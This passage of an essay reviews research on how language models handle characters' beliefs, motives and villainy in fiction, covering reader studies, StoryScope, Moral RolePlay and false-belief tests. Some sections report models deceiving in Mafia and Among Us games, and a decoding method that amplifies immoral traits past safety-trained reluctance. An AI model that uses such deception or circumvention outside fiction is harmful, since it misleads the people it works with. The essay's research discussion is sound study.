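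*MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to this. Its system has a language model plan, draft and revise a story, guided by rules from story theory. With each of the four models tested, the system scored 1.1 to 6.2 points higher on WritingBench, a general test of writing, than the same model writing straight from the request. It was the only multi-stage system in the comparison to improve on the unaided model. On LongStoryEval, a test for long stories, the gain was more than ten points for three of the four models.

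The researchers then measured each component's contribution. Designing the story's structure improved its quality most, and revision improved it further. The character component mainly affected the characters' voices.

This result gives some support to the view that patterns suffice, since one might expect the character component to matter more if current models badly needed help with characters' minds. But a character component can make the steward sound like a steward without recording that the niece has never heard of the ledger. Planning the structure may also settle many questions of motive, because a plan that includes "she leaves because of the letter" already supplies the most important motive. A broad quality score is also a coarse measure of how well a program keeps track of characters' minds, because one careless remark about the ledger ruins the steward's plot but takes up a single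 line in a long and otherwise competent story.

The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) recommends measuring individual features of stories instead of pursuing one benchmark for narrative quality. For characters' minds, the measure could be a count of mistakes about what characters know, which would also suit a study of human writers. The survey also finds that work on generating stories lags behind work on understanding them in its use of narrative theory.

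Another approach is to let a separate copy of the model play each character. Riedl and Young describe a well-known weakness of older programs that simulated characters one by one: the characters behaved believably from moment to moment, but the plot often failed to develop. Some designers added a "drama manager", a program that nudged the characters towards a better story. Copies of a language model would face the same difficulty. Even if each copy played its character perfectly, the steward might hesitate until Tuesday, and the niece would have found the ledger by then.

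Separate copies would, however, make it much easier to keep secrets. If the copy playing the niece is never given text about the ledger, it can't reveal that the ledger exists. That would improve the story but be poor evidence that the model understands ignorance, because the designer has enforced the niece's ignorance by controlling what each copy reads. Writing her lines would be harder for a model that had read all about the ledger.

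The effect of giving a model a written record of characters' beliefs is similarly hard to interpret. If the model makes fewer mistakes with a table of who knows what, it can use the information but presumably was not keeping track well enough on its own. If the table makes no difference, the model may already have been keeping track, or it may have ignored the table. Any improvement might also come from extra drafting, since systems with several stages run the model many times for one story. The fairest comparison would withhold only the table and keep the number of drafts and revisions the same.

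## What readers and analysts find in fiction by current models

Story-planning programs kept exact records of what their characters wanted and believed, but wrote prose that was not enjoyable to read. It is hard to find out whether language models, which write fluently without any help, keep anything like those records. Most of the evidence so far comes from asking people which stories they like.

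### Ratings from readers who can't see the author

*Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Weisberg, appeared in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. The first of its three studies had 1,682 participants, up from 1,498 in the preprint. According to *La paradoja de la escritura con IA*, an article on the Spanish marketing site Reason Why, the researchers took three stories already published in literary magazines or collections and had ChatGPT 4.0 write three more with similar themes. All six were about 1,000 words long. Each participant read one story, and the label naming its author was sometimes false.

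On a scale from −3 to 3, readers rated how absorbing the AI stories were at 1.42 on average, against 1.00 for the human ones. Stories with a human label averaged 1.32 and stories with an AI label 1.10, whoever had written them. Real authorship therefore mattered about twice as much as supposed authorship, and in the opposite direction. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) gives the AI stories' lead as 8% for engagement and 6% for quality. (A percentage means little on a scale that runs through zero, but 8% is what the absorption scores give if the scale is renumbered from 1 to 7.)

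The effect of the label fits earlier findings. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes experiments in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful, understood them faster and interpreted them more richly when they thought a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. Part of what readers find in a text seems to depend on who or what they think wrote it.

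The first study used only three stories of each kind. With about 280 readers per story, the averages for these six stories are quite precise, but they are much weaker evidence about AI and human fiction in general. If each matched pair were a coin toss, the AI story would still win all three pairs one time in eight.

In the second and third studies, 424 and 481 people read stories by humans and by AI and guessed which were which. They were right 39% of the time in one study and 52% in the other, according to Il Foglio. Sears and Weisberg conclude that readers did no better than chance. If chance was 50%, 39% is noticeably worse, perhaps because some readers assumed that a human had written the story they preferred. People who said they knew AI systems well guessed better, but expertise in literature didn't help.

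The researchers' explanation is that AI stories are easier to understand and often suit readers' tastes better. Cameron Jones, a psychologist who was not involved in the research, told reporters that models learn to become an "average, inoffensive and accommodating individual" who can appeal to almost anyone. Neither explanation requires the model to have understood a character.

In The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI*, Weisberg also says that people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing requires "emotional understanding and lived experience". This could mean that short fiction doesn't require those qualities, or that the models have some of them. ChatGPT has no life outside its training to draw on, so the ratings suggest that people can enjoy a thousand-word story written without lived experience. They don't show whether such a story requires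 emotional understanding, since a model could have reused the results of other people's understanding.

A smaller, informal test had a similar outcome. In August 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words each on his blog, some by well-known fantasy authors and some by AI, and asked readers to rate them and guess which were which. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the 964 voters could not reliably tell the difference and preferred the AI stories. Lawrence (2025) warned that the test was not rigorous. The voters just happened to visit his blog, and one commented that he had voted as he read and later changed his mind.

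### Expert readers and fine-tuned models

Whether readers prefer AI prose depends on who they are and how the model was trained. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Writers and models had the same task of writing up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Readers then saw one human and one AI excerpt, both unlabelled, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The 28 expert readers were trained in creative writing and had also written the human excerpts, but never judged their own. The 516 lay readers were college-educated.

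The researchers first only prompted the models, using instructions and a few examples. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

| Model and readers | Writing quality: odds ratio (AI chosen) | Fidelity to style: odds ratio (AI chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, experts | 0.13 (27%) | 0.16 (29%) |
| Prompted, lay readers | 1.82 (57%) | 1.06 (51%) |
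| Fine-tuned, experts | 1.87 (58%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Fine-tuned, lay readers | 5.42 (70%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of a reader choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of a reader choosing the human one. Because readers chose between only two excerpts, the second odds are the reciprocal of the first, and the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability *p*, the ratio is (*p* / (1 − *p*))². The paper gives the percentages for fine-tuned models, and the rest can be calculated from this formula, which shows that expert readers chose a prompted model's prose about one time in four.

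Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference. It also made the text harder to detect: Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Stylistic features, chiefly the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of the link between an excerpt looking like AI writing and experts preferring the other excerpt when the model was only prompted, and almost none of it after fine-tuning.

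Ted Chiang's prediction that AI prose would be bland or derivative seems partly right, given these results. Expert readers disliked what the prompted models wrote, but they slightly preferred the fine-tuned models' prose, which was derivative by design, to the work of trained writers. Those writers were also imitating someone else, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would have done against work in the writers' own styles.

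### What a rating can register

None of this tests whether a writer can keep a deception going. In 450 words the niece has room to read the letter and ring for her trunk, but hardly enough to form a mistaken belief in one scene and act on it five scenes later. Chakrabarty and colleagues also gave writers and models detailed instructions about content, which may have settled much of what the characters did and felt before anyone began to write. Their results are about voice and style, which they chose short excerpts to isolate.

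Average ratings would also change little in response to a mistake about minds in a longer story. Suppose the niece mentions the ledger she has never heard of, one reader in ten notices, and each of them takes three points off a seven-point rating. The average falls by 0.3, less than the lead the AI stories had for absorption. Lay readers' tastes also varied so much that they barely agreed about quality. Their agreement was 0.08 for prompted prose, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.41 for the experts. An average over such readers will mostly reflect qualities that nearly everyone responds to, probably including ease of reading.

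Losing a comparison doesn't show that a model misunderstood its characters either, since experts may reject a passage for its clichés. To learn more about the characters, one has to look at how the stories are built.

### Turning 61,608 stories into answers

The largest attempt to do this is *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), which started with 10,272 human short stories from published anthologies. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each story and wrote a prompt that could have led to it, keeping the main characters, setting and general theme. Five other models then each wrote a story from every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models refused 24 times, which left 61,608 stories, including the human ones, with an average length of almost 5,000 words.

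The analysis went as follows:

1. For 100 of the prompts, GPT-5.1 reduced all six versions of the story to a structured outline, with entries for the characters' roles and motives, the chain of events, the order in which information comes out and so on.
2. GPT-5.1 compared the six outlines and noted where they differed. It did not know which version was the human one.
3. From these notes it proposed multiple-choice questions that might tell the versions apart. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers had 304. One asks how extensively a revelation forces the reader to reinterpret earlier scenes, on a scale from 1 to 5.
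4. Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions for every story in the collection.
5. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell human stories from AI stories by the answers alone.

The researchers left out 47 questions that depended on prose style. Using the remaining 257, the classifier achieved a macro-F1 score of 93.2% on stories it had not seen before. For human stories, F1 combines the share of stories labelled human that really are human with the share of all human stories that the classifier finds. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for AI stories. It is stricter than accuracy here because AI stories outnumber human ones five to one. A program that called every story AI would be right 83% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 45%.

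Programs that read the actual text score even higher, at over 99%, but the 93.2% is notable because it doesn't depend on the wording. When the researchers had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and redundant explanation, the score for those stories fell by only 1.6 points. Questions about characters were the most useful single group, scoring 80.2% on their own, against 74.5% for questions about plot and 67.2% for those about how the story reveals information. Dropping the character questions lowered the full classifier's score by just 1.2 points, because the other groups provided much of the same information.

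Being recognisable is not a fault, since one could presumably also train a classifier to tell Russian short stories from American ones. Whether the differences between AI and human fiction are evidence about modelling minds depends on what those differences are.

### How the characters differ

Russell and colleagues singled out about thirty "core" features that separated human stories from those of all five models. The ones that bear most closely on minds are these:

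| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| How explicitly the story states its themes (1–5) | 3.28 | 3.94 |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Characters use dialogue for philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
| Story conveys emotion mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Story conveys emotion mainly by naming it | 29% | 8% |
| Depth of access to characters' inner lives (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.93 |
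| Protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution comes through inner understanding | 27% | 47% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| Revelations force reinterpretation of earlier scenes (1–5) | 3.28 | 2.95 |

In the figures on emotion, the models named feelings much less often than human authors did, contrary to the common complaint that characters in AI fiction say exactly what they feel. The models wrote about a tightening chest, cold sweat and dimming lamplight instead of writing that somebody was afraid. They seem to follow the workshop advice to show and not tell, and to take it to an extreme.

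Describing a physical reaction also commits the writer to less than naming an emotion. If the niece puts down the letter and feels *humiliated*, she must believe it, but if her chest tightens, she may believe it or may have recognised the steward's handwriting. A writer who is vague about what the niece believes can therefore describe her physical reaction more easily than name her emotion. This doesn't prove that the models are vague about her beliefs, because a writer who knows exactly what she believes can use the same phrase.

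Interiority, the presentation of characters' thoughts and feelings, was slightly deeper in the AI stories. The measure covers how far the narration goes into characters' minds, but not whether their thoughts fit what they have seen and been told.

One of the 304 questions is whether the story states motives or leaves them implicit, but it isn't among the core features. *StoryScope* therefore doesn't strongly support the idea that models spell out motives more than human authors do. Models do spell out a story's meaning. At the end of a story about grief, for example, the narrator typically states what the character has learned.

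The protagonist's choices settle the story in 69% of the AI stories, and cause and effect link events more tightly from the first incident to the end than in the human ones. Subplots are also rarer, with none in 79% of the AI stories against 57% of the human ones. Riedl and Young's planner produced similarly tidy stories, since it rejected any deliberate action that served no intention. The figures for AI stories could be a sign that models handle character intentions well, but only in the easiest case, where one person pursues one goal. The steward's plot needs two people with conflicting aims, one of whom has misunderstood the situation and is defeated by her own choice to leave.

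Moral ambivalence is harder to interpret. To write a protagonist whose choices are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, an author has to see how the same act looks to the person doing it and to somebody it hurts, which is perspective-taking of a fairly demanding kind. Yet 38% of the AI stories managed it, by the same measure, so the models can evidently do it and choose to less often. (Whether they can write a convincing villain is a separate question.)

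Revelations that change the meaning of earlier scenes come closest to the false-belief test, because the reader first has to believe something wrong. Models write such revelations, but theirs tend to change the meaning of earlier scenes somewhat less than those in human stories. The difference is real but small, about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Human stories also use jumps in time more to delay a disclosure.

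The models also differ from one another. GPT-5.4 used gossip and rumour to drive the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44–55% for the other sources, and it went against readers' expectations more often than the other models did. Plots driven by gossip depend on who has told what to whom, but none of the core features counts how often a character acts on something she can't know.

### How far to trust the figures

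Three of the five models wrote stories about half as long as the human ones, which leaves less room for subplots and late surprises. The classifier scored the same 93.2% on stories matched for length, so length doesn't explain its success. The averages in the table aren't matched for length, so length may have widened some of the gaps. It can't have produced all of them, because a core feature had to hold for every model, including Claude and GPT-5.4, whose stories were at least as long as the human ones.

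The prompts are a bigger worry. Each one told the model the story's theme, which another model had extracted from the human version. The human author had no such instruction. A writer given a theme such as "grief isolates people" is quite likely to state it in the story, so some of the moralising may come from the prompts. An editor had also approved the human stories, and many had presumably gone through several drafts, while the models' stories were first attempts.

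Models also did nearly all of the reading. Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions for every story, including those it wrote, and if it missed a subtle twist, the story scored as though it had none. Two people checked 240 of its answers, covering 12 stories, and agreed with it at least as well as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring for ordinary cases, but 12 stories is a small sample, and a hurried annotator might miss the same subtle twists as the model.

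Two later studies had broadly similar findings, but both have limits. CASPER (June 2026) found that the protagonists of model-written stories had transparent motives and that their development came to a settled end. It tested only small or older models, and it looked only at protagonists, who may be the characters least likely to have something to hide. SAGE (September 2026) scored stories on several layers and placed the models' work below pulp fiction on some of them, but it relied on automatic judges, which can be biased. For example, *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* found that AI systems share the human preference for a human byline. Hiding the author, as *StoryScope* did, removes that bias but not a judge's preference for one kind of story.

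The newest models in *StoryScope* date from early 2026, and those in Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparison are older. Their successors may write differently. Style in particular changes quickly. GPT-5.4, for example, uses far fewer of the em dashes that once made AI prose easy to recognize.

### Why the stories explain so much

After the niece reads the forged letter, a model might write a sentence of the kind these studies describe: "Her chest tightened, the lamp seemed to dim, and she understood at last that a home is only ever lent." The sentence signals her distress twice and then states the moral. There are at least three explanations for why a model would write this, and they imply very different things about whether it understands her.

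The language model may have no working representation of her mind, including what she believes about the letter. It would then fall back on signs of distress that suit almost any bad news and a lesson that suits almost any story about a house. One could test this by changing the story so that she recognises the letter as a forgery. If she still reflects that a home is only ever lent, that sentence didn't depend on what she believed about the letter.

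Or the model may track the character's mind quite well but have poor judgment about what to leave unsaid. It may state that she is humiliated because it fails to account for the reader already knowing this. That would still be a failure to model a mind, but the reader's rather than hers. Such a model should pass the test with the altered letter and correctly answer questions about what she believes, but it would still explain her too much in its fiction.

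The third possibility is that models learn to over-explain in post-training. The people and programs that score a model's replies may reward clarity and a sense of completion, since most questions to an assistant deserve a clear answer. A model trained this way might write fiction as though the reader had asked what it meant. Lay readers' slight preference for prompted AI prose shows that such writing can win comparisons, although the people who rate replies for AI companies may have different tastes.

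The fine-tuning results fit the third explanation best, at least for prose. Further training, at a median cost of $81 per author, removed most of the features that made the text recognisable and turned the experts' dislike into a mild preference. One would expect a little training to override a habit. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found no relationship between how much text an author had written and how often readers preferred the imitation. If the models had lacked some basic understanding of people, an author's twenty novels might have taught them more of it than another author's three. Instructions and examples alone had not won over the experts, so if the cause is a habit, prompting does not easily change it.

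This doesn't rule out the first explanation, because a model that had no idea what the niece believed could still learn to sound like Margaret Atwood for 450 words, especially when given the content. The borrowed-minds argument would predict this, since an author's complete works contain the author's observations of people, and fine-tuning makes those observations easier to reuse. Success at this length shows that ignorance of minds didn't force the model to write clichés, but the model may still be ignorant of minds.

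A model can also imitate an author and still judge the reader poorly. Atwood's books show which feelings she leaves out, and a model can learn to leave out about as many without considering what any reader has worked out. The poor judgment would show in a plot that needed an unusual omission. If the niece has seen through the letter but the reader must not know this yet, the writer has to hide her thoughts until the surprise, and copying how much an author usually leaves out would not be enough to do that.

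It is also unclear whether fine-tuning changes a story's structure. *StoryScope* could recognise Gemini's stories almost as well after their clichés were removed, so prose and plot can vary independently. Excerpts of 450 words are too short to show whether a fine-tuned model would still write tidy plots that end with a moral.

Other evidence makes post-training a plausible cause of those as well. The five models came from five companies, yet their stories were much more like each other's than like the human ones. The human story was the most unusual of the six for 58% of the prompts, compared with 17% expected by chance. A model trained only to predict text should reproduce the variety of the fiction it learned from, including messy plots and unexplained endings. If its stories are mostly of one kind, something after that training has probably narrowed them. The evidence isn't conclusive,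 because the human stories came from many authors while each model is in a sense a single author, and the models may also have learned from each other's output.

The most direct check would be to have the same model write from the same prompts before and after post-training, and to apply *StoryScope*'s questions to both sets of stories. If the stated morals and tidy endings appear only in the second set, post-training is responsible. If revelations are equally shallow in both, the style learned in post-training doesn't explain the model's difficulty with what readers know.

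## How well models write villains

If post-training gives AI fiction its tidy morals, it should affect villains even more, because developers train assistants to be honest and harmless. But villains would be hard to write even without that training, because a convincing villain wants something the hero can't allow, has reasons that seem good to him, and often gets his way by controlling what other people believe.

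The steward might tell himself that he is owed the missing money because he has run the estate for twenty years on a clerk's wages while its owner sat in the sun. A writer who thinks of him only as wicked will struggle to decide what he says to the niece at breakfast.

A menacing villain is easier to write than a scheming one. Suppose a steward is plotting against a young heir. If he blocks the office door and remarks on how deep the lake is, he frightens her, but he also ruins his plan, because she writes to her uncle. To scheme well, he has to stay pleasant. He says he is sorry to hear her news, offers to carry her trunk, and hides that he knew what her letter said before she opened it.

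### From paragons to villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how faithfully language models play good and bad characters. Their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, uses scenes from an existing collection based on novels and sorts the characters into four levels:

- **Moral paragons** are virtuous and altruistic, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*.
- **Flawed-but-good characters** mean well but have faults or use questionable methods.
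- **Egoists** put their own interests first and may manipulate people, without necessarily being malicious.
- **Villains** set out to harm others or cause chaos, like the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon.

Only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection are villains, so the researchers built a balanced test set of 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 at each of the four levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the levels and described each character using a list of 77 traits. The model under test received a character's profile, the scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor.

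Another language model then listed every inconsistency between the performance and the profile, and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score for a character was

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*,

where *D* is the sum of these ratings, *D*ₘ is the highest single rating and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for longer parts, which offer more chances to go wrong. A character who speaks six times and has one inconsistency rated 4 scores 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5.

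The table gives the average for all the models and the scores of seven of them.

| Model | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.41 | 3.34 | 2.95 | 2.96 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (reasoning) | 3.37 | 3.12 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.42 | 3.27 | 2.97 | 2.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 3.37 | 2.89 | 2.56 |
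| Grok 4 Fast | 3.25 | 3.09 | 2.67 | 2.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 3.08 | 2.63 | 2.48 |
| Qwen3 Max | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.33 |

Most of the drop in scores comes between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists, so models seem to have trouble with selfish characters, not just malicious ones. From paragons to villains, scores fall by 0.59 points in total, about as much as the formula deducts for one extra minor inconsistency per character. The drop is consistent across models, but it is too small to show that they play heroes well and villains terribly.

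Yi and colleagues attribute the fall to safety training, and point out that models known for strong safety training did especially badly. Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th of 18 for villains, although it was near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the chatbot they prefer. The scores of the four Claude versions tested fell by 0.64 to 0.81 points from paragons to villains, more than average. But the score of Grok 4 Fast, which doesn't have the same reputation for caution, fell by 0.75, so reputation doesn't reliably predict the size of the fall here.

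### Shouting instead of scheming

In one scene, Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the novel, she tries to seduce him. In Claude Opus 4.1's version, she calls him an "arrogant fool", and he threatens to send her back "in pieces". The judge deducted 16 points from this version and 8 from GLM-4.6's, in which the two characters probe each other with smiles and veiled provocations. Yi and colleagues say models often replace manipulation with open aggression like this, but they don't count how often.

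The researchers suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than aggressive language. Their explanation depends on some such difference, because a model that simply avoided harm would have made Erawan gentler. But a writer who couldn't think of a scheme for Maeve might also fall back on a shouting match, so the scene fits equally well with the rival explanation that deceit is harder to model than kindness.

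The figures for individual traits don't distinguish between them either. Characters with negative traits lost 3.41 points on average, against 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, the hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52) had some of the largest losses. But loyal villains lost 3.74, and even loyal paragons lost 3.43, slightly more than manipulative villains (3.39). Each character has about six traits, so the average for one trait also reflects the others.

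The results for individual villains are no clearer. Francis Begbie, the brawler in *Trainspotting*, was one of the easiest to write, which fits the idea that menace is easier to write than scheming. But the hardest was the killer in *The Alienist*, whose listed traits include violence and paranoia but not manipulation. Yi and colleagues (2026) left the trait-by-trait figures out of the published version and kept only the three averages.

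### How far to trust the judge

Yi and colleagues don't name the model that scored the performances or report checking its scores against people's. They adapted their method from CoSER, the benchmark that supplied the scenes. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) reports that CoSER's judge agreed with human judges 68.6% of the time when it was GPT-4o and 77.5% when it was DeepSeek-R1. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the best language models identified the speaker in a dialogue only about 69% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. A judge normally sees the speakers' names, so it wouldn't make that mistake, but it may be similarly poor at telling whether a line suits a character.

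Random errors in the judge model's scores would be more likely to hide a difference between heroes and villains than to create one. Bias is a bigger concern, because the judge has also had safety training and might give a villain a lower score for being nasty, even when the character should be.

A later study makes this less likely. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared how five open models, some newer than those in Moral RolePlay, played moral and immoral characters. GPT-4o, as judge, scored all five significantly lower on immoral characters. Human raters scored a sample of performances by two of the models in CoSER scenes, and also gave immoral characters lower scores on average. On a five-point scale, one model averaged 3.19 for moral characters and 2.69 for immoral ones, and the other 3.63 and 3.39. However, there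 were only three raters, and only one of them rated each performance.

Jun and colleagues also found that models played newly invented characters about as well as famous ones, so the models probably weren't relying much on memories of particular villains. Scores fell most steeply when a character's goals and morals were immoral, and much less when only the personality traits were, so models could apparently reproduce a villain's temperament better than his aims.

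### The same model before and after training

Comparing a model before and after safety training could help explain why it plays villains poorly. If the training is the cause, the model should play villains worse after it than before. If deceit is simply harder to model, the model should play villains worse than heroes from the start, and further training shouldn't make its villains worse.

Jun and colleagues could check this because the developers of OLMo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, released versions from several stages of its training. The earliest version tested had been trained on examples of good replies. The next had also gone through preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. The last had also been trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In the table, "immoral" scenes are those in which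 at least two of the three characters were immoral.

| Stage | Fidelity to character: moral | Fidelity to character: immoral | Story quality: moral | Story quality: immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of good replies | 15.88 | 13.44 | 32.45 | 26.66 |
| Preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 | 46.08 | 39.95 |
| Checkable tasks | 15.24 | 7.58 | 49.71 | 42.72 |

Preference training nearly halved the model's fidelity to immoral characters and left its fidelity to moral ones almost unchanged. The stories with immoral characters improved a great deal, even though their villains became less villainous. The difficulty of deceit can't explain this result on its own.

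This is the best evidence for Yi and colleagues' explanation, but it comes from one family of models. The earliest version had already been trained on an assistant's replies, so it doesn't show how a pure text predictor would play a villain. Preference training also rewards qualities besides safety, such as clarity and politeness, and nobody has separated their effects. The stories with immoral characters were also already worse before preference training. Jun and colleagues accept that conflict and manipulation may be inherently harder to model.

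The researchers also rewrote moral characters' profiles to make the characters immoral, keeping the length and style the same. The overall score of one large model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 38.06 to 15.89, and changing only the characters' goals produced about half of that fall. This shows that villains don't score badly only because they come from harder books. But the original villains scored 29.66, far above the rewritten ones, so immorality can't be the whole cause of the fall. Perhaps the rewritten characters no longer fit their scenes.

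### Turning up the villain

If a model knows how a villain should behave but holds back, it might be possible to bring that behaviour out without teaching it anything. Jun and colleagues tried this by running a model twice for each word, once with the villain's full profile and once with the immoral parts removed. They then exaggerated the difference between the two sets of predictions:

adjusted score = full-profile score + (full-profile score − cleaned-profile score),

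where each score is the logarithm of a word's probability, up to a constant.

Suppose that with the full profile, the steward is as likely to lie to the niece as to confess. With his criminal aims removed, he is four times as likely to confess as to lie. Including the aims therefore multiplies the odds of a lie by four. The method multiplies them by four again, so he becomes four times as likely to lie as to confess.

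Amplifying the immoral parts of a profile raised the fidelity of immoral characters from 6.39 to 14.38 in a small Qwen model, slightly above the score for moral characters. In Mistral Small it rose from 15.78 to 24.38, nearly closing the gap with moral characters. People also rated the immoral characters higher, though only slightly for Mistral Small. The increase is also evidence against the possibility that the judge penalizes nastiness, since the scores would then have fallen.

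The method adds no information about villains, so these models must already have had some that they underused in their ordinary output. This doesn't show that they could plot like the scheming steward, because fidelity means behaving as the profile describes, and a model can do that without working out how the niece will interpret the letter.

### Knowing a character and playing one

Another way to tell reluctance from inability is to ask the model about the villain's plan and compare its answers with its portrayal. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *ANIMASK*. They stopped 40 stories roughly 50 to 70% of the way through and had six language models each play the characters in all 40 from there, with nothing directing the plot.

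The researchers interviewed the characters throughout each story about their knowledge, relationships and traits. Average scores for their answers ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100 and did not decline over time. But the stories became flatter and cooler than the human authors' versions. Only seven of the 240 ended with a goal achieved, and the most common ending was a standstill in which everyone kept their aims and waited.

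To find out why, Zhang and colleagues examined 3,846 decisions. They ranked each action by how hard the character pushed, from giving way to crossing a line through means such as force, theft or deception. They then had the model make each decision again with only basic facts and memories, without the character's profile. On about one decision in six, the model without the profile held back where the profile called for pressing on. A character's interview score did not predict how much the profile changed the model's choices.

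A steward played this way could say in an interview that he must get the niece out of the house before Monday, but then spend the weekend polishing the silver instead of trying to make her leave.

However, five of the six models did cross a line about four times in five when a profile called for it, so refusal alone doesn't explain the results. Their caution mostly concerned ordinary pressure, which no safety rule forbids. The study can't show whether models understood a scheme they failed to carry out, because the interviews didn't ask characters how they would deceive anyone and the study grouped deception with violence.

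Models also differ in how cautious they are. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) had three models play a menacing game character while simulated players put pressure on the role. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to break character, whereas two open models stayed in character even when the player signalled that they should stop. Breaking character is unusually clear evidence of reluctance, but the role only required the models to be frightening.

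### Deceit in a good cause

Games that require lying show more directly whether models can deceive. Kao (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had copies of GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia, in which a few players hide their role from the rest. Another model then read the transcripts and tried to identify the hidden players. It did worse on these games than on 28 games between humans, so GPT-4o deceived at least that judge better than people did. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, found less success across 1,100 games of Among Us, a similar game. Models playing impostors mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, and this rarely helped them win.

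A model's disposition alone can also make it worse at playing a deceiver. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment that altered the internal activity of models playing impostors in Among Us to make them more honest. Their win rate fell from 51% to 5% or 20%, depending on the method, with no measurable loss of general ability. Safety training might similarly make models worse at writing villains, though the experiment doesn't show this.

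None of these studies compares heroes and villains whose parts require equal amounts of deception. The niece and the steward could provide that comparison. In the version where she has read the ledger and pretends to believe the letter, she deceives him at least as elaborately as he tries to deceive her, but for a good reason. If a model plays her well and him badly, the problem is more likely to be his immorality than the deception. If it plays both badly but can manage an honest niece and a menacing steward, the problem is probably the deception. Moral RolePlay weakly suggests that immorality is the problem. Its six manipulative characters who were flawed but good lost only 3.06 points on average, less than manipulative egoists or villains, but six characters are far too few to settle the question.

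For now, a weak villain is poor evidence that a model can't represent one, because the model may have more information about the villain's aims than its fiction shows. But reluctance from safety training doesn't explain every mistake. If a character mentions a ledger she has never heard of, the model has probably lost track of what she knows, since safety training gives it no reason to make that error.

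## Tests of whether models keep track of who knows what

Slips like the niece's remark about the ledger are hard to catch in a model's own fiction, so most researchers give models a finished story and ask what a character in it believes. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski did this with false-belief tasks much like the one about the moved chocolate. GPT-3.5 got 93% of them right, about as many as a nine-year-old would, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). For a stricter version, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of these, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) compares to how six-year-olds perform. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of training, and another group credited GPT-4 with "a very advanced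 theory of mind".

Within weeks, Ullman (2023) objected in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, showing that slight changes to the tasks reversed the results. In one of Kosinski's tasks, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible. GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. Ullman argued that researchers should start out sceptical and give such failures more weight than a high average score. A model could also fail this version because it doesn't connect "transparent" with being able to see inside, which would be a problem with its understanding of physical objects more than of minds.

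### Where Liam looks for the radish

One test item shows why a right answer proves little. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reproduces it from ToMi, a widely used set of short template stories. Liam, Jackson and Owen enter a front yard, where there is a radish in a crate. After Liam leaves, Owen moves the radish to a bottle. The test question is whether Liam will look for the radish in the crate or in the bottle.

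The intended reasoning has four steps:

1. Liam was in the yard while the radish was in the crate, so he knows that it was there.
2. He left before Owen moved it, and nobody has told him about the move.
3. He therefore still believes that it is in the crate.
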